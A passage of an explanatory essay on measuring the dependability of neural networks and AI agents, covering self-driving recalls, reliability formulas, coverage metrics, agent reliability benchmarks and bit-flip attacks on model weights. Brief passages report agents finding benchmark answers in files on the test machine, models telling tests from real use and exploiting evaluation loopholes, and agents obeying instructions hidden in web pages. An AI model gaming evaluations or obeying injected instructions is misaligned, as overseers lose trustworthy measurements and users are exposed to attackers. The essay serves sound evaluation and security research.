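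Waymo then filed two more recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes both. The recall over closed freeway lanes involved no reported collisions or injuries, and Waymo was still working on a fix. The recall over officers directing traffic by hand followed a collision, and Waymo had finished the software update before filing.

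Waymo's overall crash record is nevertheless good. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The department's finding is compatible with this because closures make up a small part of all driving, so even very bad behaviour there would hardly change the average. Whether a car that enters a closure kills someone also depends on where the workers are standing, so a regulator who waited for a collision would be relying on luck.

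These incidents don't establish that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers. That would require knowing how often people drive into closures too. But the incidents do show that counting crashes or completed trips isn't enough to judge safety, because a taxi can drive through a work zone without crashing and still deliver its passenger on time.

### Three outcomes instead of two

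*Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to separate reliability from safety when testing a neural network, by sorting every test into one of three outcomes. In a success, the network completes its task without causing harm. In a task failure, it doesn't complete the task but causes no harm. In a harmful failure, it causes harm, whether or not it completes the task.

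Every test has exactly one of these outcomes, so their probabilities add up to 1:

*D* + *U*ᵀ + *U*ᴴ = 1

Here *D* is the probability of success, *U*ᵀ is the probability of a task failure, and *U*ᴴ is the probability of a harmful failure. O'Brien and colleagues call *D* "ML Dependability", which differs from dependability in the 2004 sense. *U*ᵀ and *U*ᴴ add some of the information about severity that *D* lacks. For example, a network with 95 percent successes and 5 percent harmful failures has a higher *D* than one with 90 percent successes and 10 percent task failures, but most people would feel safer near the second.

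The paper's introduction describes harmful failures as those that violate a safety constraint, but its formal definition requires actual harm. The difference doesn't affect the paper's experiment, where the only constraint is to avoid a collision. It would matter for Waymo, whose cars violated a constraint on Route 101 without hurting anyone. The introduction's version is more useful because it lets testers count dangerous behaviour before it injures somebody.

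### Predicting performance in new conditions

Developers usually test a network in one set of conditions and use it in another. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a vision network tested in Palo Alto and used in Seattle, where the weather is different. They wanted to predict its performance in Seattle without collecting and labelling new images there.

They define a scenario as one complete set of conditions and goals. Let π(*x*) be 1 if the network succeeds in scenario *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability of meeting that scenario in operation. The probability of success is the sum of *p*(*x*) × π(*x*) over all scenarios.

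Usually there are far too many scenarios to test each one. The researchers therefore divide them into regions, such as "light rain at dusk". The probability of success is exactly the sum, over all regions, of the probability of being in the region times the success rate there. Nobody knows the success rate in operation, so they substitute the rate from the tests:

*D* ≈ Σ *p*(*r*) × *s*(*r*) / *n*(*r*)

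In this formula, *p*(*r*) is the probability of region *r* in operation, *n*(*r*) is the number of tests in that region, and *s*(*r*) is the number that succeeded. Counting task failures instead of successes gives *U*ᵀ, and counting harmful failures gives *U*ᴴ.

Suppose a detector succeeds in 99 percent of dry scenes and 90 percent of rainy ones. If 5 percent of scenes in Palo Alto are rainy, it succeeds in 98.6 percent of scenes there. If 40 percent of scenes in Seattle are rainy, the same detector should succeed in 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 90 = 95.4 percent of them, because it encounters more of the conditions in which it performs worse.

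The only approximation is using test results in place of operational results. It is accurate if the network performs equally well throughout a region, or if the scenarios inside the region are distributed the same way in testing and in operation. Every region also needs at least one test, and a reliable estimate needs many more.

### The robot experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tried the formula on a simulated robot that moves along a 50-inch line. Every second for 100 seconds, a small neural network moves the robot five inches forwards or backwards. The robot has to reach or pass a goal without hitting an obstacle that crosses its path. Three numbers define a scenario: the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), its starting time (0 to 10 seconds), and the goal's position (0 to 50 inches).

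The network learned by trial and error, gaining 30 points for reaching the goal and losing 50 for a collision, with smaller rewards along the way. The researchers then ran 100,000 tests, spreading all three numbers evenly over their ranges. The network succeeded in 90.35 percent of the tests, had task failures in 4.18 percent and had harmful failures in 5.47 percent.

Task failures occurred only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or less. The network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass, so it ran out of time when the obstacle was slow. Harmful failures occurred only when the goal was at 38.47 inches or more. In these cases, the network moved forwards at the wrong time, even though its training penalised a collision more heavily than it rewarded reaching the goal.

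To predict performance under other conditions, the researchers divided each of the three ranges into ten parts, giving 1,000 regions. They then checked the predictions by running another 100,000 simulations in each of four new sets of conditions. The first set had only goals from 0 to 30 inches, and the second had only goals from 30 to 50. The third kept the far goals and made slow obstacles more common, with speeds following a bell curve around 3 inches per second. The fourth used bell curves for both speeds and goals. All the predicted rates of success, task failure and harmful failure were within 2 percentage points of the observed results.

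One prediction can be checked by hand. In the original tests, goals between 30 and 50 inches made up 20/50, or 0.4, of the total, which is about 40,000 tests. All of the roughly 5,470 collisions occurred in these tests. If every goal now lies in that range and nothing else changes, the predicted rate of harmful failure is 5.47 percent / 0.4, or about 13.7 percent. For goals from 0 to 30 inches the predicted rate is zero, so the same network can be safe or unsafe depending on the goals it is given.

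The predictions were less accurate for the bell curves, partly because the formula treats all runs within a region alike. When a bell curve produced a negative speed, the researchers set it to zero. With their figures, this means the obstacle never moves in about 7 percent of runs. The formula groups these runs with all the others from 0 to 1 inch per second, although the network handled speeds above 0.80 much better than those below. Smaller regions would reduce this problem, as the researchers note, but would need more tests.

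An error of 2 percentage points is small when the harmful failure rate is 13.7 percent, but an estimate with that error couldn't show that a car causes harm less than once in a million trips. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, and about a hundred tests per region can't rule out a rare failure there.

### Removing the harm without retraining

Since all the collisions had involved distant goals, O'Brien and colleagues added what they call a safety function. Whenever the real goal was more than 37.97 inches away, which is half an inch below the danger point, the function told the network that it was at 37.97. The network's weights stayed the same, and the robot still had to reach the real goal to succeed. Another 100,000 tests gave these results:

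| | Success | Task failure | Harmful failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 90.35% | 4.18% | 5.47% |
| With safety function | 95.19% | 4.81% | 0.007% |

Harmful failures fell from about 5,470 to about 7. Some seem to have become task failures, as one would expect from a precaution, but most became successes. Given a nearer goal as input, the network waited for the obstacle to pass and then moved as far forwards as it could, often beyond the real goal. This surprised the researchers, who don't expect safety functions to increase success in general.

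The result supports Leveson's view that people can make a system safer without first making its network more reliable. But this case was easy because one number predicted all the danger, and the designers could read it and change it without making the task impossible. They also drew the new tests from the same conditions in which they had found the danger point. A pedestrian detector has no single input that an engineer could limit in this way.

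### What the formula needs, and what cameras and language lack

The formula requires a fully observed domain, meaning that a scenario's description includes everything that affects the outcome. The three numbers that describe the robot's scenario nearly meet this requirement, although random noise in its simulated sensors could still make two runs of the same scenario end differently. Camera images don't meet it, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. "A tree in the rain" describes a vast number of images, and a network may get some right and others wrong.

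A prediction can be wrong even when the probability of every region is right, if the regions leave out something that affects detection. Suppose developers describe scenes by weather and time of day, and their detector finds 95 percent of pedestrians on dry nights. If nobody in the tests wore reflective strips, the formula also predicts 95 percent for dry nights beside a roadworks site, where workers wear them. The Honda in the IIHS tests didn't slow down at all for a dummy with such strips. Because the description omits clothing, adjusting for weather or time of day can't correct the prediction.

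Describing everything by its pixels would give developers too many regions. Three variables divided into ten parts each give 1,000 regions, while ten such variables give 10 billion. If each pixel is either light or dark, the number of possible pictures of only 100 by 100 pixels has more than 3,000 digits.

Later work looked for a useful description between these extremes. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (2021), which O'Brien also co-wrote, selects a few readable features of a scene that are most informative about a network's performance. For a pedestrian detector, its predictions were within 5 percent of the observed performance on American driving images and within 10 percent on two other image collections. This makes the method usable for cameras, but the larger errors are a problem for predicting rare and harmful failures. The selection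 also depends on which features people recorded.

The formula also requires the probability that an input falls in each region during operation. Software engineers call this distribution an operational profile, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) draws on their earlier work. Weather records can supply part of the profile for a car. It is harder to find out how often the car will meet a road closure with misplaced cones. An attacker can also change the profile by making the rarest inputs common.

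More of the assumptions fail for language models. Prompts have no natural regions in which a model performs about equally well, since adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer. The operational profile changes as people discover what a model can do and use it for new tasks. Many models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Developers can account for the randomness by repeating tests, and they can sort requests into types and weight each type by how often users make it. This gives a rough forecast of success if the test requests of each type resemble the real ones.

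Harmful failures are harder to forecast because testers often can't tell from a model's output whether it would cause harm. In the robot simulation, a collision was visible at once. But if a model gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the outcome depends on whether the reader is a pharmacist who notices the error or a parent who follows the advice, and the test includes neither.

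## Measuring the qualities that make a network dependable

Nobody can test a network in every situation it will meet, so developers also measure qualities that should go with few and mild failures, such as the variety of its training images or the consistency of its answers. Such a measurement supports trust only if a less dependable network would have scored worse. A simple count of training images doesn't meet this condition, because ten thousand photographs of one sunny street give the same count as ten thousand taken all over the country but will produce a much worse detector.

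A number that passes this test is still of little use unless it is measured under realistic conditions, someone has set an acceptable value beforehand, and nobody can raise it without improving the network.

### Four qualities of a driving network

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to measure the dependability of neural networks in automated cars. It proposed eight metrics meant to cover four qualities. A network is robust if distorting its input, by accident or on purpose, has little effect on its answers. It is interpretable if people can understand important aspects of what it has learned. Completeness means that the training data cover all the important scenarios, and correctness means that the network does its task without errors.

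Cheng and colleagues' main measure of completeness counts pairs of conditions. Three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), three road surfaces (stone, mud, tarmac) and two road shapes (straight, curvy) make 18 full combinations, which is manageable, but 40 yes-or-no conditions would make about a trillion. They therefore ask only that the images include every pair of values. The road example has 21 pairs: 9 of weather and surface, 6 of weather and shape, and 6 of surface and shape. An image of a sunny, straight stone road covers three pairs, and one of a rainy, curvy tarmac road covers another three, for a score of 6/21. Adding an image of a cloudy, curvy mud road raises the score to 9/21, while another sunny, straight stone road would add nothing. The 40 yes-or-no conditions have only 3,120 pairs to cover.

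Developers can use this score to choose which photographs to take next. But it measures only the images, so two networks trained on them get the same score even if one has learned nothing. Like O'Brien and colleagues' regions, it also leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list.

Another measure tests the network itself, and it could reveal that a detector recognises pedestrians by the stripes of a zebra crossing. The developers cover a small patch of the image, run the network again, and repeat this across the whole image. A position is "hot" if covering it pushes the network's confidence below a chosen limit, and the score is the share of hot positions that lie on the object. In one illustration, 5 of 9 hot positions lay on the pedestrian's body, so the score was 5/9. A detector that relied on stripes would score low because most of its hot positions would be on the road, and that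 would be a good reason to photograph people away from crossings. Somebody has to outline the object in every image before the score can be calculated.

For robustness, Cheng and colleagues measure how much confidence the network loses when someone alters the image:

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ minᵢ [*f*(*T*ᵢ(*x*, ε)) − *f*(*x*)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's confidence in the right answer for image *x*, each *T*ᵢ is a way of altering the image, and ε limits how strong the alteration may be. For each of the *n* images, the developers try every alteration on their list and keep the result for the one that lowers confidence the most, then average these results. In the paper's example, the network's confidence that an image showed a car fell from 0.91 to 0.69 under the worst of three alterations, which gives −0.22.

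Whether that loss matters depends on the rest of the system. With SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, a fall from 0.91 to 0.69 wouldn't change the detector's report, but a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would make it miss the pedestrian. The average doesn't show this difference. It also covers only the alterations on the list, so it doesn't guarantee how well the network would perform under the worst one an attacker could find.

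Cheng and colleagues also weight wrong answers by their severity, much as O'Brien and colleagues later separated harmful failures from task failures. More plus signs mean a heavier penalty:

| What is there | Network says pedestrian | Network says vehicle | Network says nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| Nothing | + | + | correct |

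This is an improvement on plain accuracy, but the weights are judgements about a particular system. Reporting a pedestrian who isn't there gets the lightest penalty, which makes sense for a warning light but not for automatic braking.

The paper doesn't test whether networks with better scores fail less often. Its authors had built a tool to find out how useful the measures were in industrial projects, and they described a validated set of measures as their ultimate goal.

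### The toolkit and Audi's project

*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) implements several of these measures in open-source software. A diagram links each measure to a claim about one stage of the network's development and use, from collecting the data to driving on the road. In one example, six photographs of a German motorway covered 32 of 57 pairs of conditions. The software then suggested the most useful next photograph, a right-hand bend on a cloudy night with a dry surface and the car in the inner lane, which would cover 7 more pairs.

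One network in the paper chooses which car an adaptive cruise control should follow. It has slots for up to ten detected cars and must never choose an empty one. The kit also analyses this network mathematically to find out whether any input within stated limits could make it choose an empty slot. If the analysis rules this out, the evidence is stronger than any number of passed tests, but it covers only that one property. For use on the road, the kit stores the patterns of active units seen in training and raises a warning when a new image produces an unfamiliar pattern.

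A test on traffic signs shows that a network's robustness can depend on the type of disturbance. Random noise cut the network's confidence in one sign from 100 to 16.6 percent. Across the whole set of signs, the network performed well in haze and fog but poorly in snow and under deliberate attacks.

Audi was developing a component for highway manoeuvres at level 3, where the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. According to the paper, a proprietary version of the kit helped engineers understand and improve the component's quality. The paper gives no figures for the improvement, so the project shows that the method is practical for industry but not that it made the car safer.

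### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, because a line that no test has run may contain a bug. Counting lines of code is of little use for neural networks, since almost any image runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) adapted the idea by measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Neuron coverage does vary. In three networks, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons. Researchers could reasonably hope that tests with higher coverage would find more faults.

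Cheng and colleagues doubted the value of counting individual active neurons in 2018, because a single neuron usually has little connection to the network's final answer. They preferred to count combinations of two or three neurons in a layer. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the same six neurons have 67 percent coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17 percent at 0.75.

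Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested the idea. They took two standard methods for altering images to fool a network and added a term that activates more neurons. They used these methods to generate 2,095 test sets, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks that classified digits or photographs or steered a car. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 results.

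In this study, a "defect" is an altered image that fools the network, so the results don't cover faults that appear without an attacker. Harel-Canada and colleagues write, "We do not claim that NC is useless", and warn mainly against generating tests to raise neuron coverage. They add that code coverage, which programmers still use widely, may not correlate with finding defects either.

Other studies also question the value of coverage. *DeepXplore* and its successors found many faults while raising coverage, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the simultaneous search for hostile inputs was probably what found them. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that higher coverage had only a limited correlation with robustness. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for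 Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that coverage was also ineffective for prioritising tests.

In response, Yuan and colleagues proposed a new measure in 2023, Neural Coverage, which uses no threshold and measures how the outputs of a layer's neurons vary together. It outperformed the older measures in their experiments. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For a single neuron, Neural Coverage is the variance of its output. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no test was removed. Yuan and colleagues had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if the tests with +5 and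 −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to tell when they have done enough.

A more promising response is to measure the test inputs instead of the neurons. Kim and colleagues report that one such measure, how well the tests cover combinations of learned image features, correlates strongly with finding faults. Neuron coverage has not been shown to do so, and a developer who reports 90 percent neuron coverage gives little more reason to trust a network than one who reports 60 percent.

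### Four qualities of an agent

Language-model agents need measures that allow for their randomness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to define twelve, in four groups:

| Quality | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | outcomes, actions and costs over repeated runs of the same task |
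| Robustness | accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats or rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | the agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

They use "reliability" for the whole group and acknowledge that it overlaps substantially with dependability. They leave out availability and maintainability, which depend mostly on the computers that run the agent. They also say that their scores don't measure reliability in the classical sense, which is the probability of working without failure. Calculating that probability would require an agreed definition of failure and a known operational profile, and agents have neither.

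Outcome consistency shows how the scores work. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that completes a task in 5 of 10 runs scores (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0, the lowest possible value. An agent that completes it in 9 of 10 runs scores 0.8² = 0.64, and one that completes it every time scores 1. An agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

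A consistency score distinguishes agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always completes the same 60 percent of its tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.04. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

However, a task that an agent fails in 9 of 10 runs also scores 0.64, and one it fails every time scores 1. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that model completed only 20.5 percent of its customer-service tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76. The score is therefore informative about dependability only alongside accuracy. It also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which gives an agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each run an average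 score of 0.2.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60 to 54 percent when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9. For predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent is 90 percent confident, the squared difference is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

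The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of it because an average can conceal a rare disaster. Their safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

where the severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 percent of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent scores 0.99, so including safety in the average would raise its overall score. The researchers treat safety as a separate hard constraint instead. Even the separate score needs care, since an agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks also scores 0.99. Users need to see the frequency and the severity as well as their product.

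### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, agents handle bookings and refunds for a simulated airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Those errors had distorted accuracy scores and also made agents look overconfident when they were confident and right but the answer key was wrong.

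Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results, averaged over both benchmarks. The least accurate agent completed 16.7 percent of its tasks and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate completed 80.0 percent and scored 0.85. The most reliable agent scored 0.87 and completed 74.6 percent of its tasks. Reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

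The individual results are more useful to developers than the total score. Most agents coped well with broken tools but did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

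The size of the lag depends partly on the scales. Every agent scored between 0.84 and 0.99 for robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability total, so the total couldn't vary as much as accuracy did. It may be fairer to compare how far the agents fell short of perfect scores. From the least to the most accurate agent, the share of failed tasks fell by three quarters, from 83.3 to 20 percent, while the distance from perfect reliability fell by half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability still lags by this comparison, but by less.

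In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss other ways they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but they think this would take 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy for high-stakes autonomous work. Extending the trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

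Two problems with the first version show how easily such scores can be wrong. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so 4 successes in 5 scored the same as 3 in 5. Four readers noticed, and the researchers corrected it. The researchers also discovered that agents could find the answers to GAIA in a file on the test computer or on public websites, and blocked access to both. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn more broadly that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

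The study also doesn't test attacks. Its faults are random, such as a tool timing out, and a model rephrased the instructions the way ordinary users might. An agent that scores 0.95 for robustness on these tests may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

### Newer models

Later tests that include models Rabanser and colleagues didn't cover give partly different results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2, which was also in the Princeton study, succeeded in 46 percent of single attempts, and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was 12 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58 percent and 47 percent. Consistent success therefore improved much more than accuracy on this benchmark.

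If GPT-6 Astra had a 58 percent chance of success on each task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 tries. Its successes must therefore be concentrated in tasks that it completes almost every time. It ranked fifth for single attempts but second for 20 successes in a row, just behind Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3, by contrast, completed 94 percent of the tasks at least once, but its chance of 20 successes in a row was only 18 percent. That may be fine for someone who can check the results and keep the best one, but not for a company that lets the agent issue refunds unattended.

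The harness also affects reliability. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 engineering tasks, each in two harnesses. The chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed three times in a row was 64 percent in the first harness and 72 percent in the second. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in the second harness, reached 79 percent. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark, so some of the differences they found between models might change in another harness.

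Average scores can hide inconsistency between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet model five times on 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs. Across the models tested, the average score barely changed between runs because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. Small benchmarks add more uncertainty, since one task out of 26 changes the score by almost 4 percentage points. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs, differences between tasks, and uncertainty in the estimate.

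### Who has to justify relying on the answers

None of these scores defines how well an agent must perform to be good enough. For banks and similar firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting the measures separately and setting minimums before testing begins. Otherwise, a firm could choose minimums that its agent has already met.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examines the same question in public services, where officials may rely on AI to sort and summarise evidence. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups that differed, for instance, in whether they gave the model examples or asked it to reason first. All eight had an accuracy between 68.2 and 70.3 percent, measured against human coders' labels. Yet 24.3 percent of the questions received different labels depending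 on the setup. Even pairs of runs with identical setups disagreed on 2.8 percent of the labels.

Consistency did not prove correctness either. For 191 questions, all eight setups agreed with each other but not with the human coders. The coders could be wrong in some of these cases, but the setups' agreement adds little evidence of that because all eight used the same model. On another question, where the setups disagreed, an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial trouble. The coders and five setups filed this under crime, while three setups chose social welfare.

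Yorke also found that the choice of procedure could change the results substantially. Dropping every question on which the setups disagreed raised the standard setup's accuracy from 69.6 to 79.0 percent without changing any labels. A rule for sending uncertain answers to a human reviewer flagged 41 percent of answers in one setup and 0.9 percent in another. In setups where the model reasoned first, the rule may have used the model's confidence from before it reached a final answer, so the comparison is better evidence about this rule than about the model. An official who knew only that "a human reviews uncertain answers" could not tell which of these rates applied.

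The experiment covers one task and one older model, so its percentages won't apply to other systems. Tests can measure how much answers vary, but not how much variation is acceptable for a given use. Differences in labels may do no harm if officials are only exploring a subject, but could send money to the wrong place if officials allocate it by topic.

Yorke then analysed 37 British and European policy documents to see who has to make that judgement. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires suitable measures and thresholds to be fixed in advance, but it largely lets the provider (the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it) choose them. British guidance gives more of the checking to the public body that uses the system. As an example, one framework suggests that reviewers should find more than 80 percent of sampled answers acceptable.

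Yorke accepts that organisations need some freedom here, because tasks differ, but wants them to justify how they use it. A short record would state the intended use, the exact version tested, any cases left out, how much individual answers changed, and who is responsible for the assessment. Providers would have to supply the information that users need to check the record. The provider and the user can be the same organisation. A public body that builds a classifier on a bought-in model may count as the provider under the AI Act, and for some high-risk uses the Act lets providers assess their own systems.

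## How a security breach becomes a safety failure

Developers who measure a network's accuracy and consistency usually assume that nobody is trying to make it fail. But an attacker who alters a pedestrian detector's weights can stop a car from braking for people, which endangers them as much as a badly trained detector would.

### What security covers

Security combines confidentiality with two attributes of dependability, integrity and availability, which Avižienis and colleagues define more narrowly for security:

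| Attribute | In dependability | In security |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | readiness for correct service | readiness for authorised actions only |
| Integrity | no improper alterations | no unauthorised alterations |
| Confidentiality | not included | no unauthorised disclosure of information |
| Reliability, safety, maintainability | included | not included |

If a worn memory chip changes a detector's weights, the detector has lost integrity, but nobody has breached its security. The same is true if an engineer with permission to update the car installs the wrong file. Since safety isn't one of security's attributes, connecting the two means showing how a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability can hurt someone.

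Bloomfield and Rushby write that, strictly, security concerns the effect of the environment on the system, and dependability concerns the effect of the system on the environment. They then set the distinction aside and treat the two together. The distinction describes the order of events in an attack on a car, where an intruder acts on the detector and the car then acts on the pedestrian, but it doesn't match the attributes in the table. For example, radiation that alters a weight is an effect of the environment on the system but not a security breach, while a leak of camera footage is a typical security failure even though the information flows out of the system.

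### The argument

The claim that a security breach can cause a safety failure rests on five premises:

1. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences, whatever their cause.
2. An attack is a malicious external fault, which needs a vulnerability to do harm.
3. Trained networks have vulnerabilities.
4. Some of the errors that attackers cause in this way lead to an action before anything stops them.
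5. Some of those actions have catastrophic consequences.

If all five are true, a security breach can cause a safety failure. This is a modest conclusion, since it requires only one possible case. The likelihood of such a case in a particular system depends on how easily an attacker can reach the neural network and what safeguards prevent a wrong answer from harming someone.

### Does the cause matter?

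The definition of safety doesn't refer to causes. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic if the harm it causes is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or so much greater that the two can't be compared. An attacker who makes a photo app label dogs as cats has breached its security, but the harm is far below that threshold.

Other definitions are less clear about whether sabotage counts. Leveson's covers only unplanned losses, which would exclude sabotage if read literally, but only the saboteur planned the loss, not the car's owner or the injured pedestrian. A manufacturer might also object that its safety engineers are responsible for broken parts and bad designs but not for criminals, and that may be a fair way to divide work or blame. The injury is just as severe, though, and a safety analysis that leaves out attacks will underestimate how often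 such injuries happen.

### What an attacker needs

The premise about vulnerabilities is nearly true by definition, because after any successful attack somebody can point to a missing protection and call it the vulnerability. The premise becomes useful when engineers name the missing protection beforehand and decide whether to add it. Avižienis and colleagues note that a vulnerability can result from developers' deliberate decision to limit protection in order to save money or make a system easier to use.

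For example, many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, can detect and correct errors in their memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report in *GPUHammer* that systems with one common model, the NVIDIA A6000, leave this feature off by default. Turning it on uses about 6.5 percent of the memory, and it slowed the machine-learning programs they tested by 3 to 10 percent. An owner who leaves it off keeps that memory and speed but leaves the system vulnerable.

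An attacker can give a neural network a hostile input, such as an adversarial example for a classifier or a hidden instruction for a language model. An attacker can also change the network's weights or training data. Accidents also corrupt weights and training data, which makes it possible to compare an attack with an accident that has the same effect.

### One flipped bit, two causes

Avižienis and colleagues mention an attacker who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer, causing errors that bypass the software's security. A cosmic ray can also cause a memory error. In their scheme, both are external faults that arise during use and affect hardware, but a person caused the hairdryer fault and meant harm.

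Suppose one of a pedestrian detector's weights is 0.5, stored in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent *e*, and ten bits give a fraction *f*:

value = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

For 0.5, *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary, and *f* is 0. If a cosmic ray or an attacker flips the first of the five exponent bits, *e* becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. A unit in the network then multiplies its input by this number and passes a huge result to the next layer, where it can outweigh everything else. As a result, the detector may give the same answer for every image. The calculation is the same whatever caused the flip, so a diagram in *Rotated Robustness* (2026) uses one path through the network for both causes.

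The effect of a flip depends greatly on the bit's position. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would hardly ever change an answer. Lin and colleagues measured both effects on an A6000 using Rowhammer, a known weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to some cells disturbs their neighbours. They attacked five image classifiers that choose among 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

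| Bit flipped | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest bit of the exponent | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 71.26% | 71.24% |

In this experiment, the attacker's program shared the GPU with the victim's, error correction was off, and the figures show the worst of 50 attempts on each network. The researchers found only eight bits they could flip in the parts of memory they examined, and none on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080. The experiment is good evidence of how much damage one flipped bit can do, but not of how easily someone could reach the computer in a car.

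### Chance and choice

Unlike a cosmic ray, which strikes at a random time and place, an attacker can choose a moment when the network is in use and target the bits that matter most.

Most bits in a neural network's weights have little effect on its accuracy. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), flipping the signs of up to 100,000 randomly chosen weights did not consistently lower the accuracy of many networks, but flipping the signs of the largest weights disrupted most of the networks.

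*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) explains one source of this difference. To save space, developers often store weights as 8-bit integers, which also limits how much a single bit flip can change them. But they keep a few other numbers at higher precision. In one image classifier, ResNet18, flipping a random bit in the higher-precision numbers cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the 8-bit weights cut it by a median of 0.

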